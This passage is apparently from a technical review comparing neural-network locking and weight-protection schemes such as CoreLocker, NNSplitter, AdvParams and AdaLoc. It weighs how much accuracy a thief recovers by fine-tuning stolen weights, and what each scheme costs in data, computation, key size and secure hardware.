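| CoreLocker, DenseNet-40 | 5,000 | 94.04% | 10.03% | 33.93% | 28% |
| CoreLocker, ResNet-164 | 5,000 | 94.71% | 10.00% | 35.09% | 30% |
| CoreLocker, VGG-19 | 5,000 | 93.52% | 10.00% | 39.52% | 35% |
| NNSplitter, VGG-11 | 5,000 | 92.39% | 10.78% | 48.75% | 47% |
| AdvParams, ResNet | 1,000 | 92.02% | 10.86% | 43.80% | 41% |
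| AdvParams, ResNet, method-aware attacker | Not stated | 92.02% | 10.86% | 62.03% | 63% |

The table doesn't support a ranking of the locks, although CoreLocker looks strongest. No two locks were tested on the same network, and CoreLocker's results vary by 7 percentage points between networks and also vary between trials. The average gain for VGG-19 was 29.52 points with a spread of 9.05, so a trial one spread above the average would have recovered 46%, almost the same as NNSplitter.

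The attackers' data and effort differed too. AdvParams faced an attacker with a fifth as many images, which makes its 41% look worse. But that attacker made 100 training passes, while the main accounts of the other two tests don't give a number. Longer training would have helped the attacker, because accuracy was still rising when Xue and colleagues stopped. Between the 90th and 100th pass, it rose by about 1 point on CIFAR-10 and 7 points on Fashion-MNIST.

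Each lock's inventors also ran the attack on it themselves, and they had little reason to look for the settings that would most help an attacker. All these shares are therefore minimum estimates of what a determined attacker could recover.

### Comparison with a new model

A thief with 5,000 labelled images could also train a new network from random weights. The stolen weights help accuracy only if fine-tuning them gives a better result than this. The thief who fine-tuned the CoreLocker model got 35%. If a new ResNet-164 trained on the same images scored 60%, training from scratch would have been the better choice, whereas if it scored only 20%, the stolen weights would have added 15 percentage points.

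None of the three papers includes this control in its main experiments. Without it, the recovered share doesn't show how much useful information the lock left behind.

Tests on fully encrypted models give a rough idea of what the control might look like. Alam and colleagues gave an attacker 10% of the training data for each of their three Deep-Lock networks, and accuracy stayed at chance throughout. *Device-Bind Key-Storageless Hardware AI Model IP Protection* (2022) reports much higher accuracy for an attack on another scheme that can encrypt every layer. With up to 10% of the data, the attacker's convolutional network reached 96.02% on handwritten digits and 80.06% on Fashion-MNIST.

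If the encryption in the 2022 scheme leaves nothing useful in the weights, its attacker was in effect training a new model. A thief with a Deep-Lock model could do the same by replacing the encrypted weights with ordinary random ones. The Deep-Lock result shows that encrypted weights are a bad starting point for training, but it doesn't show that a thief with this much data can't get above 10%. Encrypted weights may be a bad starting point because scrambling the bits of a floating-point number can turn a small weight into an enormous one.

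For CIFAR-10, the closest figure comes from HPNN, the lock that flips neurons' signs. Alam and colleagues cite the HPNN paper as reporting that an attacker with 10% of the data reached 78.53% on CIFAR-10 and 82.43% on Fashion-MNIST. The Fashion-MNIST figure is only about 2 points higher than the result for the fully encrypted network, so the stolen HPNN weights may not have helped much. In that case, a new CIFAR-10 model trained on 5,000 images might score in the 70s. This is a loose estimate because the networks and training settings differ.

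If the estimate is even roughly right, the attackers of CoreLocker and NNSplitter did worse than they would have done without a stolen model. That is hard to believe of NNSplitter, which changed only 876 of the network's 28.15 million weights, because weights that are 99.997% correct should be a better starting point than random numbers. More likely, the attack used too few passes or changed the weights too little, and a better attack would recover much more than 47%.

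### Fine-tuning locked models on new tasks

In the AdaLoc paper, Wang and colleagues compared four locks on the same network. They locked ResNet-152 models trained to read handwritten digits and fine-tuned them on other image collections. For AdaLoc, they changed only the weights in the key. These are the accuracies without the key after fine-tuning:

| Lock | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
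|---|---|---|---|
| AdvParams | 87.19% | 91.80% | 87.01% |
| CoreLocker | 81.71% | 80.07% | 76.26% |
| NNSplitter | 90.29% | 93.40% | 86.20% |
| AdaLoc | 10.01% | 10.00% | 1.02% |

With the three older locks, authorised users got 94.27% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Unauthorised users were less than a point behind with NNSplitter, about 2.5 points behind with AdvParams and 14 points behind with CoreLocker. This gives some support to the argument that removing important weights does more lasting damage than altering a few. However, a thief would still find the CoreLocker model useful, since it is right about 80% of the time.

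The test simulates an owner updating a locked model rather than a thief with little data. Wang and colleagues describe no limit on the training images, so they presumably fine-tuned on all 50,000 from CIFAR-10, whereas the earlier attacks used 1,000 or 5,000. The network also learned a new task, so the results don't measure how much of its original ability it recovered.

Someone with all 50,000 images could get better accuracy by training a new model than by fine-tuning a stolen one, since AprilPyone and Kiya's unprotected ResNet-18 scored 95.45% on the same dataset. The AdaLoc paper doesn't report whether fine-tuning the locked models took less computing than training new ones.

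AdaLoc's 10.00% is the model's accuracy after the key was removed, with no retraining of the other 95% of the weights. AdaLoc's update changed only the key weights, so removing them also removed everything the model had learned about the new task. AdaLoc and CoreLocker both remove the top 5% of weights, so an outsider who fine-tuned a locked AdaLoc model on all of CIFAR-10 would probably get close to CoreLocker's 80%. The AdaLoc paper assumes an attacker can fine-tune the leaked model with limited data, but it reports no test of this.

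Wang and colleagues had an interest in finding weaknesses in the older locks, because AdaLoc is meant to replace them. But six of the nine AdaLoc authors had also worked on CoreLocker, so they were reporting a weakness in their own earlier design.

### The position of the lock

A lock is easier to undo when it affects only one part of the network. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *MirrorNet* with LeNet-5, a small image classifier. They trained it on CIFAR-10, then removed the last layer to imitate designs such as DarkneTZ. They replaced that layer with one that had random weights and retrained the model on 1% of the dataset, which restored its original accuracy within 20 passes.

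The attacker in this test needed so little data because the earlier layers still turned each image into useful features, and the new layer only had to learn which features go with which label. The result doesn't directly apply to CoreLocker, which damages those earlier layers instead of the last one.

Zhou and colleagues found a similar weakness when they confined NNSplitter's changes to one layer. Changing only the last layer lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. Changing only the first layer made the model useless, but fine-tuning with 10% of the training data repaired it. They also fine-tuned the VGG-11 network whose learned scales and shifts they had reset, and its accuracy rose to 59.15%. Fine-tuning recovered 58% of the lost accuracy in that network, compared with 47% under the standard NNSplitter lock, which spreads its changes across all layers.

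Training the lock into the network doesn't necessarily avoid this problem. *A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model Using Feature Maps* (2021) describes networks trained to work only when a key rearranges the values passing between their layers. Attackers who fine-tuned these networks with up to 1,000 images usually got lower accuracy than an authorised user. But they matched the authorised user's accuracy when the lock was at the third or fourth of the network's main stages.

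### Locks built in during training

Researchers have not shown that locks built in during training resist fine-tuning better than cheap ones. AprilPyone and Kiya tested their pixel-shuffling lock against a thief who picks a new key and retrains the model to accept it, with 30 passes through a small set of CIFAR-10 images:

| Block width | Wrong key, no fine-tuning | 100 images | 500 images | 1,000 images | Right key |
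|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.84% | 18.59% | 34.44% | 46.45% | 94.70% |
| 4 | 20.01% | 13.33% | 30.54% | 45.46% | 92.26% |
| 8 | 14.98% | 12.57% | 33.08% | 40.22% | 86.98% |

Fine-tuning on 100 images made the model worse, while fine-tuning on 1,000 recovered between 30% and 35% of the lost accuracy. The AdvParams attacker, also with 1,000 images, reached 37.77% accuracy after 30 passes, recovering 33% of the loss. Against attackers with the same number of images and passes, a lock that took 200 passes of training to build therefore did about as well as one that took a short calculation on 300 images. This comparison is rough because the networks differed in size.

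The test may also overstate how well the shuffling lock resists attack. A thief doesn't need a new key and could instead retrain the model on unshuffled images. With blocks of width 2, the locked model already classifies 34.39% of these images correctly, so the thief would start from a higher accuracy than in the test.

The shuffling lock in *A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model with Secret Key* (2021) offers much less protection against an attacker with more data. The attacker reached 46.73% accuracy with 1,000 images and 86.31% with 10,000. On CIFAR-100, the same increase in data raised accuracy from 12.30% to 58.99%. A model that is right 86% of the time could still be very useful to a thief, though the paper describes the lock as robust because the attacker did worse than an authorised user.

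Chakraborty and colleagues also describe HPNN as robust to fine-tuning. In Xue and colleagues' 2021 comparison, HPNN scored 89.54% on CIFAR-10 with the key and 9.37% without it. If the fine-tuning result of 78.53% is for the same network, the attacker recovered 86% of the lost accuracy. That is nearly three times the share recovered for CoreLocker on ResNet-164 with the same amount of data. However, the network may have learned much of what it needed to reach 78.53% from the attacker's own images, so this doesn't show that HPNN is the weaker lock.

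MirrorNet trains a large exposed network together with a small secret one in a trusted execution environment, so that the exposed network performs badly on its own. In the main results, the exposed network was at most 18.6 percentage points less accurate than the full model. A thief would therefore have most of the model's accuracy before any fine-tuning.

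## How to compare requirements fairly

A fair comparison covers schemes that share a goal, fixes one attacker and one level of protection, and measures the data, training and hardware each scheme needs to reach that level. The seven schemes in the yes/no table published with CoreLocker share a goal, because all of them work as locks. But the table fixes neither an attacker nor a level of protection, and a "yes" for data can mean 300 images or 50,000.

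### Schemes with the same goal

A watermark helps an owner prove theft but doesn't stop a stolen copy from working. THEMIS, a tool by Huang and colleagues, adds watermarks to models already inside phone apps, in file formats that normally let an app run a model but not change it. The tool rebuilds an editable copy of the model and calculates the watermark's weights directly instead of training them. It worked on 327 of 403 apps from Google Play. It failed on apps that resist repackaging and on those with decryption methods it didn't recognise. THEMIS needs no training or secure hardware. It can also work without labelled data, but the model's accuracy may then fall by up to 12.76%.

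Device attestation, in the sense used here, is a check that a model is approved before a device runs it. In 2019, Chen, Fu and colleagues, in *DeepAttest*, proposed such a check for device makers who want to control what runs on their hardware. Customers have to buy approved models from the maker, and the device refuses all others. The scheme has three steps:

1. The maker gives each device a secret code, 31 bits long in the experiments, and converts it into a list of target numbers f.
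2. The maker fine-tunes a model until one of its layers carries the code. This training minimises L₀ + γ × MSE(f, Xw), where L₀ is the ordinary loss, w is the layer's averaged weights, X is a secret matrix, MSE is the mean squared difference and γ sets how strongly the training enforces the code.
3. On the device, a trusted execution environment (TEE) reads the layer's weights and recovers the code. The model runs only if every bit is correct.

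Chen and colleagues fine-tuned each marked model for five passes through the data. They made 31 models with different codes for each network they tested, which adds up to 155 passes per network. The marked models' average accuracy stayed within 0.2 points of the original's. This suits the device maker, but it also means a marked model works just as well for a thief who moves it to another device.

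| | THEMIS | DeepAttest | CoreLocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Prove that a copy came from the owner | Keep unapproved models off a device | Make a copy useless without the key |
| Main beneficiary | Model owner | Device maker | Model owner |
| Stolen copy on another device | Works | Works | Fails unless the thief repairs it |
| Labelled data | Optional, but accuracy may suffer without it | Training data | None |
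| Training | None | Five passes per device code | None |
| Secure hardware | None | TEE | Depends on the attacker |

In the 2024 table, THEMIS could have had a "no" in all three columns, just like CoreLocker. The two would then have looked equally good, even though only CoreLocker tries to stop a thief from using the model.

Xue and colleagues compared schemes with different goals when they criticised DeepAttest for needing expensive hardware. AdvParams avoids that expense, but it can't do DeepAttest's only job, which is to stop a customer from running an unapproved model. Xue and colleagues also left DeepAttest out of their list of schemes that need retraining, although it fine-tunes every model it marks.

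### One attacker and one level of protection

A scheme can need few resources because it protects little. DynaMO, which disguises the weights of phone models in software, needs no secure hardware. In the tests that Huang and colleagues cite, it reduced the share of extractable weights from 98.76% to 52.52%. Comparing its requirements with those of a scheme that hides every weight would be misleading.

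The same lock can also have very different requirements at different levels of protection. An owner who removed 0.5% of the weights from CoreLocker's ResNet-164 instead of 5% would have a key a tenth of the size, but the locked model would still classify 51.9% of CIFAR-100 images correctly. With AdvParams, the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy stopped falling after about 34 weights were changed. The main experiment changed 47, so its key was over a third longer than it had to be.

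The choice of attacker matters even more. AdvParams needs no secure memory to stop an outsider, but it needs a TEE to stop someone who controls an authorised device. An owner should decide which of these attackers to defend against before comparing what schemes require.

Ideally, a thief would do no better with the stolen file than by training a new model, but the main experiments on CoreLocker, AdvParams and NNSplitter don't test this. The best common standard that published results allow is that the stolen model's accuracy is close to chance before any attempt at repair. The results of repair attempts should be included as a warning. A scheme that doesn't meet this standard should count as a failure, however little data, training or hardware it needs. AprilPyone and Kiya's pixel shuffling fails on CIFAR-10 with blocks four pixels wide, because a thief gets 27.11% accuracy when chance is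 10%.

### Measuring the costs

Four amounts can replace most of the yes/no entries: the number and kind of labelled examples, the computing time, the secure memory and the added delay.

The kind of data matters because some kinds are easy to replace. AdvParams uses 300 labelled images, which a person could label in 50 minutes at ten seconds each, and the working model could label them faster. At ten seconds each, a person would need 167 hours to label all 60,000 images in CIFAR-10's training and test sets.

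Computing time depends on the machine, so papers should name the machine used. When a paper reports no times, the number of images processed is a rough substitute. Making an AdvParams lock for CIFAR-10 involves processing at most 75,600 images, while training a network on shuffled pixels involves 10 million. If the networks were the same size, that training would take about as much computation as making 130 AdvParams locks.

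A delay figure means little unless we know how often the delay occurs. Chen and colleagues report that, assuming one check per 100 images, DeepAttest slowed models by an average of 7.2% on an Intel processor and 4.4% on a simulated graphics processor. On the Intel processor, a single check therefore takes about as long as classifying seven images. DeepAttest also runs a check whenever a model starts, so an app that opens, classifies one photo and closes could take roughly eight times as long as without the check.

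MMGuard, a lock that ties a model to one Android app, adds a delay only at start-up, which Huang and colleagues report as 449 milliseconds on average. Someone who opens the app for a single photo would notice this delay, but spread over 1,000 video frames it is less than half a millisecond per frame.

A fair comparison should list memory use, app size and accuracy separately from speed. ModelObfuscator, another software disguise for phone models, slows them by only about 1%, but it uses about 20% more memory and adds between 3.2 and 59.8 megabytes to the app. A few schemes also reduce accuracy for authorised users. In the AdaLoc paper, Wang and colleagues report that authorised users got 91.26% accuracy with AdaLoc and 94.27% with the three older locks in a test of updates to CIFAR-10.

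### When each cost arises and who pays it

A scheme can have costs at four moments: when the owner first sets it up, when the owner makes a new key, when the owner updates the model, and when someone uses the model. Let S, K, U and I be the costs at these moments. With k new keys, u updates and n uses, the totals are

owner's cost = S + kK + uU

users' cost = nI

It is better not to add setup work and users' waiting time together, because they affect different people. An owner might happily accept a slow scheme that takes no work to set up, even if a million users have to wait for it every day.

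The number of updates can change which scheme needs the least network traffic. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which 44% of organisations piloting AI models in 2024 relied on frequent updates, often weekly or monthly. With AdvParams or CoreLocker, every update changes the whole model, so a year of weekly updates to ResNet-152, which is about 223 megabytes, means sending each device about 11.6 gigabytes. AdaLoc sends only the key, which is about 11 megabytes, or roughly 0.6 gigabytes over the year. This is about 95% less traffic, even though AdaLoc's key is far larger than that of AdvParams.

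AdaLoc's key size also depends on the updates the owner expects. Wang and colleagues tested keys containing 1% to 10% of the neurons. Keys of 1% to 4% were enough for simple tasks such as CIFAR-10 but performed noticeably worse on CIFAR-100. An owner who plans only simple updates could therefore use a smaller key, though finding the right size would require some data.

The cost of data depends on who sets up the lock. An owner who trained the model can reuse labelled examples for almost nothing, while someone who bought or downloaded it might have to collect and label new ones. The 2024 table doesn't show this difference because it has the same "yes" for both.

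### What it costs to avoid using data

Avoiding one requirement often increases another. NNSplitter uses training data to find a few weights that ruin the model when altered. It altered 275 of the 11.17 million weights in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The key contains their positions and one shared value, for a total of 276 numbers, or about 1.1 kilobytes at four bytes each.

CoreLocker uses no data and removes about 5% of the weights, which would be 558,500 weights in ResNet-18. At four bytes each, they would take up 2.2 megabytes, about 2,000 times as much as NNSplitter's key for the same network. This is an estimate, because Wang and colleagues didn't test ResNet-18 or report key sizes in bytes. The total may not be exactly 5%, because CoreLocker removes whole filters and the weights linked to them in the next layer.

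Storing the positions of CoreLocker's missing weights takes very little extra space. ResNet-18 has 4,800 filters, so a list with one bit for each would take 600 bytes. The device might not need the list, since the missing weights leave blocks of zeros in the locked model.

For a language model with 7 billion weights, a 5% key would have 350 million weights and need 700 megabytes at two bytes each. The 5% is an assumption, because the CoreLocker tests included no model that writes text. Such a model might need a larger or smaller share of its weights in the key.

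The size of NNSplitter's key for a language model with 7 billion weights is even harder to predict. If NNSplitter altered the same share of the weights as in ResNet-18, it would alter about 172,000. Storing their positions would take about 0.9 megabytes at five bytes each, since four bytes can't number 7 billion positions. But in the tests, the number of altered weights grew much more slowly than network size. The smallest network had 0.28 million weights, of which NNSplitter altered 96. The largest had about 100 times as many weights, and NNSplitter altered at most nine times as many. If 275 altered weights were enough for the language model, the key would take up about 1.4 kilobytes.

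| Model | NNSplitter key | CoreLocker key at 5% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1.1 KB | 2.2 MB | About 2,000 |
| 7-billion-weight model, same share altered | 0.9 MB | 700 MB | About 800 |
| 7-billion-weight model, same number altered | 1.4 KB | 700 MB | About 500,000 |

In every row, NNSplitter's key fits in the roughly 10 megabytes of secure memory that a TEE offers. CoreLocker's key for ResNet-18 also fits, but its key for the language model would need 70 times that much memory. Ten megabytes would hold only 0.07% of the language model's weights.

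These ratios compare two particular locks and don't show what avoiding data requires in general. Zhou and colleagues also tried a data-free lock on VGG-11 that reset 5,504 scales and shifts. Its key would be 22 kilobytes, about six times the size of NNSplitter's for the same network, while a 5% CoreLocker key would be 5.6 megabytes. However, the reset gave weaker protection than NNSplitter. Deep-Lock also uses no data and needs only one master key, but the device has to decrypt every weight for every query.

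### The table with amounts

The rebuilt comparison adds three schemes to the original seven: AdaLoc, Deep-Lock and TEESlice, which runs a small trained part of the model in a TEE and the rest on a graphics chip. The first table lists what each scheme needs for set-up. "Not reported" means the scheme's paper gives no figure.

| Scheme | Labelled examples | Computation | Secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPNN (Chakraborty and colleagues) | Full training set | Full training run | One bit per protected neuron |
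| Chen and Wu | Full training set, raw and processed | Full training run | A pattern or a small network |
| Fan and colleagues | Full training set | Full training run | The passports |
| AprilPyone and Kiya | 50,000 images | 10 million images processed | One ordering of 48 values |
| AdvParams | 300 images | At most 75,600 images processed | 94 numbers, 0.4 KB |
| NNSplitter | Training and test data | Repeated search, time not reported | 276 numbers, 1.1 KB |
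| CoreLocker | None | Ranking the weights, time not reported | About 558,500 weights, 2.2 MB |
| AdaLoc | None | Ranking the weights | About 558,500 weights, 2.2 MB |
| Deep-Lock | None | Encrypting each weight once | One master key |
| TEESlice | Full training set | About one ordinary training run | The trained slices |

The sizes for NNSplitter, CoreLocker and AdaLoc are for ResNet-18. The AdvParams size is for a smaller network with 850,864 weights, but its key would probably not be much longer for ResNet-18, since AdvParams changed only 48 weights in a network with 23 million. The entry for AprilPyone and Kiya is for blocks four pixels wide, which do not meet the standard of near-chance accuracy.

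The second table lists the later requirements. Its entries are based on the assumption that AdvParams, CoreLocker and AdaLoc restore the model in ordinary memory, which is enough to stop an outsider but not someone who controls the device.

| Scheme | New key | Model update | Each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPNN | New training run, or reversed signs in some layers | Training with the flips in place | Flip signs on a special chip |
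| Chen and Wu | New training run | Training with the secret module | Perturb the input |
| Fan and colleagues | New training run | Training with the passports | Compute scales and shifts |
| AprilPyone and Kiya | New training run | Training on shuffled images | Shuffle the input |
| AdvParams | Repeat the set-up | Repeat the set-up and send the whole model | Nothing extra |
| NNSplitter | Repeat the search | Repeat the search and send the whole model | Correct some outputs in a TEE, delay not reported |
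| CoreLocker | Needs a different selection rule | Rank again and send the whole model | Nothing extra |
| AdaLoc | Needs a looser selection rule | Train 5% of the weights on new data and send the key | Nothing extra |
| Deep-Lock | Encrypt again | Encrypt again and send the whole model | Decrypt every weight |
| TEESlice | Encrypt the slices again | Train the slices again | Run about 5% of the computation in a TEE |

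The "new key" column shows a problem with CoreLocker: if the model hasn't changed, the ranking picks the same weights and produces the same key. Wang and colleagues present quick key generation as an advantage, but they are referring to generating a key after a major update to the model. An owner whose key has leaked would have to remove a different set of weights, which might lock the model less well. AdvParams chooses its layers at random, so it can produce a different key for the same model.

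### A phone app whose owner has the data

Suppose a developer sells a phone app that runs a ResNet-18 image classifier. The developer trained the classifier on their own photographs and updates it every month. Anyone can install the app on a phone they control, so the developer should plan for an attacker who can read the phone's memory. A reasonable goal is for this attacker to do no better than someone who can only query the model.

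CoreLocker needs no data, but that doesn't help this developer, who has plenty. The 300 images AdvParams needs cost the developer nothing, and 12 locks a year would involve at most 907,200 images, less than a tenth of the 10 million in one training run. But neither lock reaches the required level if it restores the complete model in ordinary memory.

NNSplitter's key would fit easily in a phone's TEE. The TEE would also have to disguise its results, which would add to a delay that Zhou and colleagues don't report. Even with disguised results, an attacker with 10% of the training data might recover about 47% of the lost accuracy by fine-tuning, as in the test on VGG-11.

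TEESlice comes closest to the required level, although attackers did somewhat better against it than against a model kept entirely in a TEE. It needs training data and a training run, but this matters little to a developer who trains every month anyway. Its published speeds come from a desktop computer, so the developer would have to measure its speed on ordinary phones.

The main obstacle is the hardware, because the users own the phones. Huang and colleagues say that phones still lack widely adopted tools for running models in TEEs, and that each design needs support across different model formats, software libraries and chips. The developer should therefore first find out how many users have a phone that could run the protected model. If there are too few, the developer could run the model on a server, which protects the weights but needs an internet connection. If the app has to work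 offline, the developer could encrypt the file to discourage casual copying and add a watermark during the monthly training. These measures would take few extra resources but would not stop a capable thief.

### A language model from a reseller without the data

Suppose a reseller downloads a language model with 7 billion weights and sells it to companies that run it on their own machines. The reseller has no training data, so CoreLocker looks like the obvious choice.

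The reseller first has to check whether a thief could download the same model. If the model is public, there is nothing to protect. If the supplier fine-tuned it from a public model, a lock might be easy to undo. The thief could compare the locked file with the public one and replace any weights that differ unusually. With CoreLocker, the thief could replace the zeros with the public model's weights.

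Those replacements would not be exact. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning barely changes most weights but changes the largest ones more, and CoreLocker removes the largest ones. Still, a similar attack recovered most of the accuracy of an image classifier whose largest 1% of weights were in a TEE. A lock is more likely to protect a model if its supplier trained it from scratch and never published a version of it.

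If the reseller is worried only about outsiders stealing the file, ordinary encryption needs fewer resources than CoreLocker. In the SecNeuron experiments, encrypting a model with 6.7 billion weights took a little over two minutes. Encryption needs no data or training, and its key takes up a few dozen bytes instead of 700 megabytes. The customer's machine has to decrypt the whole model when it loads, but not for every query. CoreLocker would be more useful for a trial version that still partly works, but making one takes labelled data.

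AdaLoc wouldn't reduce the reseller's update traffic. It saves traffic only if every update changes only the weights in the key, and here the supplier decides which weights to change.

If customers themselves might copy the model, the reseller needs secure hardware. TZ-LLM runs a whole language model in a phone's TEE and requires no data or training. Huang and colleagues report that it delays the first piece of output by 5.2% to 28.3% and slows the rest by 1.3% to 4.9%. Suppose an unprotected model takes one second to start its answer and ten more to finish it. Protection would then add about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to the 11-second total, or about 2% to 7%.

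Customers with their own servers could instead use graphics processors that have built-in protection. These processors are expensive, and customers that don't already have them would have to buy them. The reseller wouldn't have to pay for data and training, but it would have to trust customers not to attack the hardware in their own buildings. A reseller that can't trust its customers can keep the model on its own servers and sell access to the model's answers.
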